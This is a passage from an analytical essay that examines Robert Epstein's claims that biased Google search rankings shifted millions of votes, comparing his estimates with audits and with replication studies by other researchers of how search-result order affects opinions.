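In a later study of the 2018 and 2020 elections, published in *Nature* in 2023, Robertson and his colleagues found that people chose to visit more partisan news than Google showed them. Some of the slant in what people read after a search therefore comes from their own choices.

The largest of these audits covered the 2018 midterms. Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find* reports that Danaë Metaxa and colleagues searched for every candidate for federal office over six months and collected about 4 million links from Google's first page. They scored news sources by whether the people who shared them on Twitter had retweeted Clinton or Trump in 2016. Most sources were near the centre, with a slight tilt to the centre-left, and the researchers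 found no bias for or against either party.

Epstein reached the opposite conclusion about the same election in a 2019 conference paper on the ten days before the vote. Both conclusions could be right because the two studies scored different things. Metaxa and colleagues scored outlets, so an article in a centrist newspaper that damaged a Republican would count as neutral, while Epstein's raters scored the article itself. His method comes closer to measuring what might influence a voter, but the Stanford sample is far larger and its scores do not depend on paid raters' opinions of the candidates.

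Google's vice-president Karan Bhatia told senators that "Google is not politically biased" at the hearing where Epstein testified in July 2019. *Testimony of Karan Bhatia* (Bhatia, 2019) reports that people clicked on search results at similar rates whether the page linked to a Republican or a Democratic member of Congress. Click rates measure what users do with results and reveal little about how Google ranks them. Bhatia also cited a study by *The Economist*, which modelled how often each news site should appear, based on its output, reach and accuracy, and compared the predictions with 175,000 links from Google's News tab. The magazine found no favouritism, but its test covered only the News tab, and the result depends on its measure of accuracy.

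In ABC News' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024), computer scientists Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell said that proving bias in Google from outside would be extremely difficult. Joachims noted that if Google's users lean one way and search more for their own candidates, the results could lean that way too.

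### Where the 2.6 million comes from

The figure of 2.6 million votes did not come from the monitoring project. In a white paper passage quoted by The Daily Signal, Epstein and his colleagues describe it as a prediction he made in articles from February 2016 onwards, by extrapolating from the mathematics of the 2015 paper. He began collecting search results that spring. Yet in 2019 he tweeted that the level of bias he had found "was enough to convince between 2.6 & 10.4 million undecided voters" to support Clinton.

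Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that the white paper contained too little information to judge the estimate. Kruzel asked Epstein for his formula and assumptions and got no answer.

In *The Power of Big Data to Control the Outcome of Elections*, a short paper for a London School of Economics symposium, Epstein (2016) calculated that Google could have shifted between 239,000 and 956,000 votes in the Brexit referendum. The high estimate is four times the low one, as in his American estimates. The two figures he most often quotes from the 2015 paper, 20% and 80%, have the same ratio. If he multiplied a number of undecided voters by 20% for the low estimate and by 80% for the high one, that number was about 1.2 million.

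| Vote | Epstein's range | Undecided voters implied |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit referendum, 2016 | 239,000 to 956,000 | 1.2 million |
| US presidential election, 2016 | 2.6 to 10.4 million | 13 million |
| US presidential election, 2024 | 6.4 to 25.5 million | 32 million |

This is a reconstruction, and Epstein has explained the range differently. He told senators in July 2019 that it depended "on how aggressive they were in using the techniques" he had studied, including search suggestions as well as rankings. But the match is close in all three cases. If the reconstruction is right, the upper estimates apply a figure from a few dozen moderate Republicans choosing between Australian politicians to every undecided voter. The number of undecided voters would also have risen from about a tenth of the votes cast in 2016 to about a fifth in 2024, which is hard to believe.

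Epstein also appears to use the totals inconsistently. In the white paper, he and his colleagues compare the 2.6 million with Clinton's popular-vote lead of 2,864,974 and conclude that her lead might have been "negligible" without Google's bias. This treats 2.6 million as a change in the margin, which is correct for a VMP calculation in a two-way race that starts level, but it means that only 1.3 million people switched. For Brexit, he turned 956,000 shifted votes into a winning margin of 6.6%. Those votes are only 2.8% of the 33.6 million cast, so he must have counted each one twice, as a loss for Remain and a gain for Leave. If the 2.6 million shifted votes in 2016 were counted the same way, removing them would have cut Clinton's margin by 5.2 million and given Trump the popular vote.

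This kind of calculation doesn't account for how biased Google's results really were. The 20% comes from experiments with heavily one-sided rankings, and Clinton's advantage in the real results may have been much milder. Nobody can estimate the real effect from the experimental figure without knowing how the effect changes with the strength of the bias.

Michael McDonald, a political scientist at the University of Florida, doubted that experiments on an Australian election could apply to an American one, where voters have party loyalties and plenty of other information. Epstein's general defence is that he has run "dozens of controlled experiments in the U.S. and other countries". The experiment in his 2015 paper that comes closest to meeting McDonald's objection took place during the Indian campaign, and the favoured candidates gained 3.6 percentage points. The same gain among 13 million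 undecided voters would be about 470,000 votes. Even this estimate holds only if they all searched, Google's results were as one-sided as the experimental ones, and the effect lasted.

Rick Pildes, a law professor at New York University, accepted that technology companies could sway elections but called it "massively irresponsible" to claim to know so specifically what had moved millions of voters. Epstein told senators that he knew the number from his experiments and that 2.6 million was a "rock-bottom minimum". Pildes has the stronger argument. Experiments can show how a given ranking affects the people who see it, but not how many voters saw such a ranking in 2016, so they can't establish a minimum above zero.

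### Trump's tweet and the question of intent

On 19 August 2019, Trump tweeted that Google had "manipulated from 2.6 million to 16 million votes" for Clinton. Epstein objected that his upper limit was 10.4 million. Trump may have had a different figure in mind, since Epstein had told the Senate a month earlier that technology companies could shift more than 15 million votes in 2020.

PolitiFact rated the tweet "False". Kruzel argued that the white paper does not explain its method, that other academics doubted its findings and that Trump had inflated the top figure. The inflated figure was Trump's error, but the first two reasons show only that the claim lacked support, so "unproven" would have been a better verdict on Epstein's own estimate.

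Epstein also objected to the word "manipulated", telling Kruzel, "I have never said that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election". In 2023, he told the Senate that Google had shifted those votes "using subliminal techniques". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because using techniques to shift votes is deliberate. He had already implied that Google acted deliberately in July 2019, when he remarked on how "aggressive" it had been.

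Epstein had once been more cautious. *Leading internet expert Robert Epstein believes Google meddles* (Creighton, 2024) quotes his earlier comment to *Science* that Google's algorithm was deciding close elections "without any intervention by anyone working at Google". In the 2016 symposium paper, he conceded that "we cannot know for sure" whether Google's rankings were biased, though he also wrote that Google had probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections.

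Epstein's case for intent rests largely on circumstantial evidence. He points to the Clinton campaign's links with Google, donations by Google employees, and a leaked video of Google's leaders expressing dismay after Trump's victory. The Wall Street Journal also published emails in which employees discussed adjusting search functions in response to Trump's travel ban. This material makes a motive plausible, but the video and emails date from after the 2016 vote, so they cannot show what Google did before it.

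### Larger panels and larger numbers

Epstein has since expanded the monitoring. His panel had 2,742 voters in ten swing states for the 2022 midterms and more than 13,000 in all 50 states by December 2023. In written testimony to the Texas Senate in May 2024, he reported a panel of more than 14,500 registered voters and an archive of over 90 million search results, video recommendations and other items. The expansion answers the complaint about 95 recruits, but it does not separate the influence of Google's ranking from that of the news it ranks.

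The panels also led Epstein to accuse Google of favouring Democrats in its voting reminders. He said that in 2020 no conservative on his panel saw the reminder to vote on Google's home page, and Law Officer quotes him describing the split as "100 percent versus zero percent". In Texas he testified that Google was sending Democrats reminders to register at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. If he is right, this would be more direct favouritism than a slanted ranking, because the company writes its own reminders. But the reminders would work by raising turnout, so the experiments on undecided voters do not show how many votes they added.

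Outsiders would need the records to rule out innocent explanations, such as differences in location, browser settings or time of day. Epstein's public dashboard summarises his findings, and he says his data would be admissible in court in 15 states. But outsiders cannot use these summaries to rescore the pages, check who was on the panel or repeat the analysis, as they could with the full data from the 2015 experiments.

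He also credits the monitoring with changing Google's behaviour. He says that after three Republican senators wrote to the company in November 2020, it stopped the reminders and "turned off the political bias in its search engine" the same day. He told the Texas senators that results had become steadily less biased since he announced the nationwide panel in November 2023. Both claims rest on timing, and the news stories Google was ranking also changed over the same periods.

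His estimates of how many votes Google shifted have grown. He put the number at 6 million or more in 2020, and The Western Journal's *Google Helped Steal 2020, 2022 Elections* (2024) reports that he believed Google's bias had shifted as many as 80 million in the 2022 midterms. Only about 110 million people voted that year, so the second figure is conceivable only if he counted each person's votes in several contests separately.

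Epstein told the US Senate that Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024 "if no monitoring system is in place". Trump then won both the Electoral College and the popular vote. Epstein could say that the monitoring had restrained Google, but two weeks before the election he was still accusing it of favouring Democrats with its reminders, according to NewsBusters' *Epstein Shocks Kennedy Jr, Shares Disturbing Influence Google Has on Elections* (2024). He could also say that Trump would have won by millions more votes without Google's influence. But the result is equally compatible with Google having had no effect, and Epstein did not specify any outcome that would have counted against his forecast.

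## Repeat experiments by Epstein's group and by others

Any researcher can repeat the kind of experiment on which Epstein bases his vote totals, although nobody can rerun the 2016 election with different search results. A repeat by the same team can show that the first result was not a fluke, but it will probably share any flaw in the team's materials or methods. A repeat is more convincing if new collaborators helped design it, and the strongest check is a test by people with no connection to the original experiment.

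Epstein writes that SEME has been "partially or fully replicated multiple times". *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) cites 15 works for this, and Epstein is an author of eight of them. Epstein and colleagues' 2025 paper on repeated exposure cites 13, and he is an author of six. Both papers cite the same seven studies by other researchers.

None of the seven repeats the election experiment, and most tested something else. Motahhare Eslami's team studied biased hotel ratings on Booking.com and how users reacted to them. Ramona Ludolph's team tested whether warnings helped people who were given an even mix of pro- and anti-vaccination websites in random order, so the ranking was not biased. Alexander Haas and Julian Unkel studied how credible people find search results, and Ujué Agudo and Helena Matute studied algorithms that recommend political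 candidates and dating partners. Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos examined which news Google brings to people's attention, and the 2025 paper also cites their work as a study of whether search results are biased.

The other two studies are more relevant. Frances Pogacar's team found that slanted search results changed people's decisions about whether medical treatments work. But Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, reported that the order of results had no effect on how much people changed their minds.

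Two studies that neither list includes offer better outside support. Ahmed Allam, Peter Schulz and Kent Nakamoto published two experiments on vaccination in 2014, a year before Epstein's paper, in which they manipulated Google's output. Epstein has described their work inconsistently. He and Li wrote that it "did not measure opinion shifts", but in the 2025 paper he credits it with showing that biased results affect views on the value of vaccinations. Draws and colleagues also count it as evidence of attitude change, along with a study by Ryen White and Eric Horvitz that compared slanted pages of results with balanced ones. So researchers unconnected with Epstein have found that slanted results can change opinions, mainly about health, but they have not confirmed the size of the effect on votes that he reported.

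### The experiment on the 2015 British election

The closest thing to a repeat with new collaborators is *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), which added David Lazer and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, where Robertson had also moved. But Epstein and Robertson had already presented what appears to be the same experiment without them in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2016), so Lazer and Wilson may have influenced the analysis more than the design. The team released its code and data.

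The researchers recruited 3,600 people on Mechanical Turk in the days before the election, in which David Cameron faced Ed Miliband. Participants came from 39 countries, but 86% were from the United States and 11% from India, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other 37. The researchers used the same procedure as in the online American experiment in the 2015 paper. For the 30 search results, they chose the 15 web pages that most strongly favoured each candidate.

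A third of the participants received no warning about bias. Another third saw a banner saying which candidate the rankings favoured. The rest saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured. Without a warning, VMP was 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the earlier experiment. The banner alone reduced it to 22.1%, and the banner with labels to 13.8%.

| Experiment | People in biased groups | Net gain for favoured side | VMP | Percentage-point shift |
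|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK election, no warning | 800 | 153 | 39.0% | 19.1 |
| UK election, banner | 800 | 88 | 22.1% | 11.0 |
| UK election, banner and labels | 800 | 52 | 13.8% | 6.5 |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 31 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 42 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 24 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

Without warnings, 182 of the 800 people who saw biased rankings switched to the favoured candidate and 29 switched away from him, so 26% changed their vote. In the control group, whose results alternated between the candidates, 52 of the 400 people switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a total of 23%. People were therefore almost as likely to change their vote when the ranking was neutral, and the bias mostly affected which candidate they switched to. This suggests that many participants had only a very weak preference for their first choice.

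Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the results, in effect an "equal-time rule", eliminates SEME completely. This is true almost by definition, because the alternating ranking was the control condition and favoured neither candidate. The finding about warnings is more informative. People who saw the warnings spent more time on lower-ranked pages, especially from the 16th result, where the results began to favour the other candidate.

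Warnings also changed how noticing the bias was related to VMP. With no warning, VMP was 67.9% among the 8% who noticed the bias and 36.8% among the rest, a statistically significant difference. With the banner alone, it was 16.7% among those who noticed and 23.6% among the rest. Epstein and colleagues repeat the earlier suggestion that people who spot a slant by themselves take it as a recommendation, and add that a warning may make them suspicious. People might also have taken the warning as a hint that the researchers did not want them to follow the ranking.

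The paper is much more cautious than Epstein's public statements. It says that it tested "maximal experimental manipulations" and that readers should treat the results as an "upper-bound" on the influence of biased rankings on undecided voters. Yet Epstein has called his vote estimate for 2016 a minimum, and he argues that repeated exposure would make the effect larger in real life than in experiments. Both positions can be correct only if repeated exposure increases the effect by more than milder bias and competing information reduce it, which no experiment has shown.

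### Other topics and other platforms

Epstein and Li tested whether the effect extends beyond elections. They asked 1,137 Americans on Mechanical Turk about one topic each: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. People took part only if they said they had no strong beliefs about their topic. On all three topics, opinions shifted toward the view the search ranking favored, by 9.5 to 14.7 percentage points.

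These results extend the effect to new topics but are not independent of the earlier work. Epstein's institute ran the experiments in March 2016, eight years before publication, with the same mock search engine and almost the same questions. The researchers did not disguise the bias, and half of the participants who saw slanted results about fracking noticed it. Many participants could therefore have worked out what the experiment was about.

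Epstein's group has since reported similar effects on simulations of other services. In an experiment on targeted messages, VMP was 32.4% when participants saw one negative tweet about a candidate among 30 neutral ones, and 87.0% when they saw five. The group also reports that search suggestions can shift votes. The 2025 paper on repeated exposure has the following results for people who saw similarly biased material three times:

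| Simulated service | Candidates | VMP after first exposure | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Trump and Clinton | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Twitter | Morrison and Shorten | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa | Morrison and Shorten | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

The table shows much larger effects for tweets and voice assistants than for search results, but the difference could come from the candidates as easily as from the services. The search experiment used two of the most famous people in America, whom participants rated at about 8 out of 10 for familiarity, while the other two experiments used the Australian politicians Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten.

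Each search raised VMP by less than the one before, although Epstein and colleagues call the effect of repeated exposure additive. The increase was 14.3 percentage points after the first search, 5.9 after the second and 2.4 after the third. If the gains keep shrinking, the hundreds of exposures that Epstein imagines would add little to the effect of the first few. All three searches took place in one session, with the same questions after each, so the experiment does not show what happens over a campaign.

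In another 2025 paper, Epstein and colleagues exposed 536 Americans to biased material on simulations of all three services. VMP rose from 42.4% after the first simulation to 66.7% after the third. The Twitter part did not involve ranking. Participants saw an alert, apparently from the company, saying that one candidate had been "caught spending taxpayer money on lush vacation in Mexico". The candidate named depended on which side the participant's group was meant to favour. An accusation of corruption can be expected to hurt a politician about whom voters know nothing else.

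Most of these later studies also used paid online volunteers, a forced choice and an immediate retest, so they share the original's weaknesses. They also cast doubt on the claim that particular groups are especially vulnerable. In the 2015 online experiment, Republicans shifted more than Democrats, but in the experiment with three services, VMP was 62.0% for liberals and 35.3% for conservatives. These results do not contradict each other, because the manipulations were different, but they suggest that a group that is vulnerable in one experiment may not be vulnerable in another.

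### Order effects and exposure effects

The 2015 experiments did not establish why the order of results matters. Researchers call it an order effect if people give more weight to a page because it ranks highly, and an exposure effect if people are persuaded by reading more pages from the side at the top. Epstein favours an explanation based on trust. He argues that because most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is usually at the top, people learn to trust top results on every subject.

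Draws and colleagues designed a study to isolate the effect of result order, and preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Their 364 participants had mild opinions on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Everyone saw ten search results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes exploring them. The order had little, moderate or extreme bias. In the extreme version, all five results on one side came before the five on the other.

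Most participants changed their minds, by an average of 1.06 points on a seven-point scale, but the size of the change did not differ significantly between the three levels of bias. In a further analysis, the data were about 8.6 times more likely if ranking had no effect than if it had one. This looks like a clear failure to replicate the search engine manipulation effect (SEME).

The main analysis had a serious limitation, however, because Draws and colleagues measured how far people's views moved but ignored the direction. They had originally planned to include direction, but half the rankings favoured each side, so opposite movements could have cancelled out. Measuring movement towards the side each ranking favoured would have solved both problems. In the British election experiment, 26% of people changed their vote with biased rankings and 23% with neutral ones, so a test that ignored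 direction would have nearly missed a shift of 19 percentage points.

Draws and colleagues found signs of an effect when they looked at the direction in which people's views moved. With extreme bias, people who saw the supporting side first moved 0.50 points towards it on average, and those who saw the opposing side first moved 0.17 points the other way. The gap of 0.67 points is about half a standard deviation. It was 0.17 points with moderate bias and 0.02 with little bias. This analysis was not planned, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered result, but the pattern is what would be expected from SEME.

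The participants' clicks suggest that the cause was exposure to more pages from one side. With extreme bias, pages supporting a side made up 74% of those people opened when that side came first and 32% when it came last. People who opened a higher proportion of pages supporting a side tended to move further towards it, with a correlation of 0.34. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, the order made no detectable difference. However, that group is too small to rule out a modest order effect, and people chose for themselves what to open.

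Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) report similar findings in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*. They showed American adults up to ten results on a controversial question, in either the most balanced or the most one-sided order, and measured their opinions before and after on a seven-point scale. Across all 225 trials with real web pages, the ranking did not significantly predict opinion change, but it did in the 99 trials in which participants opened at least one page. In another 200 trials, which used articles written by a language model, the ranking had no significant effect, but participants opened an article in only 19 of them.

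In a pooled analysis of the 118 trials with clicks, changing the order from balanced to completely one-sided moved opinions by about 0.37 points. Two rankings with opposite slants would therefore produce a gap of about 0.73 points, close to the 0.67 that Draws and colleagues found. The result is still fragile, because its p-value is 0.032 and Ziems and colleagues compared several subsets of the data. Limiting the analysis to people who clicked also weakens the benefit of random assignment, because the ranking may influence who clicks.

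If people mostly open the top results, a biased ranking can do harm by influencing what they read, whether or not they trust a page more for being first. But the remedy depends on whether order or exposure matters. If exposure is what matters, a search engine does not need to follow Epstein's proposal to alternate every result, and a reasonable mix on the first page may be enough.

Most of this research deals with people who have weak opinions. For a preregistered study, *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) recruited 257 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms, and gave them rankings that leaned against those views. The more biased rankings led people to open a narrower range of viewpoints and more pages they disagreed with. But 19% opened no pages, and about two-thirds of these had seen the more biased rankings. The study shows that rankings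 can affect what people with strong views read, but Cau and Tintarev don't report whether anyone's opinion changed. They also cite an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people opened a similar range of viewpoints whether the rankings were biased or balanced.

### Answers in place of rankings

Epstein and Li end their paper by asking whether increasingly powerful generative AI will serve humanity's interests. The closest evidence on this question from Epstein's group comes from its simulation of Alexa. In one version, participants chose questions about the candidates' policies from a list of ten and heard answers that favoured one candidate. VMP was 43.8% after one answer and 65.8% after six, but the share of participants who suspected bias also rose, from 4.9% to 40.7%. The group has also tested answer boxes above search results. People who saw an answer box opened fewer pages,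 and their votes shifted further if the box had the same slant as the results.

Reading an AI-written answer is more like taking part in these experiments than like reading a ranked list of search results. The user may read only one account, with no lower-ranked results to correct its slant. But the simulated assistant gave fixed answers about politicians whom participants did not know, whereas someone using a chatbot can ask for the other side, question a claim or request a source. The experiments show that one-sided answers can sway people who know very little about the politicians, but they cannot show how far a real AI system would sway a voter, or whether such systems favour one party.

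### Why the results differ

Participants' knowledge of the subject seems to explain much of the variation in VMP across Epstein's own search experiments. VMP was 37% to 39% for Australian and British politicians who were unfamiliar or only moderately familiar to most participants. It was 17.8% for the origins of sexual orientation, which participants rated 7.3 out of 10 for familiarity, and 14.3% for a first search about Trump and Clinton. If that last group started out evenly split, a net 7% or so switched. The British experiment only partly fits this pattern, because people who knew the candidates well shifted less towards Cameron but more towards Miliband.

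Epstein's rankings were also more extreme than most others. In the British experiment, participants had to go past 15 results for one candidate before reaching any for the other. Draws and colleagues put five results from each side on a single page, and the gap almost disappeared when they mixed the order a little. This provides some of the missing evidence on how the strength of the bias changes the effect, and suggests that a mild bias may have little effect.

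The effect also depends on people reading something. Epstein and colleagues told participants in the British experiment to do at least some research, and in the 2016 search experiment on Trump and Clinton they removed anyone who left without opening a page. Ziems and colleagues kept people who opened nothing, more than half of their sample for the test with real web pages, and found no significant effect overall. Removing these people is reasonable for studying how persuasion works, but it inflates an estimate of the effect on everyone who searches.

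The choice of measure also affects the size of the measured effect. When people must pick one of two candidates, a slight shift in opinion can change the vote of someone who is nearly indifferent, even though it would be a small movement on a scale. But this cannot account for all of the difference. On the 11-point preference scale in the British experiment, the groups with opposite rankings ended up 2.7 points apart, or 27% of the scale's range, compared with 11% in the study by Draws and colleagues.

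All these teams measured opinions in the same session as the search, so delay does not explain the differences. Epstein and Li concede that the changes they produced "might have been as ephemeral as search results typically are". A second questionnaire a week later would be a cheap way to test whether the changes last.
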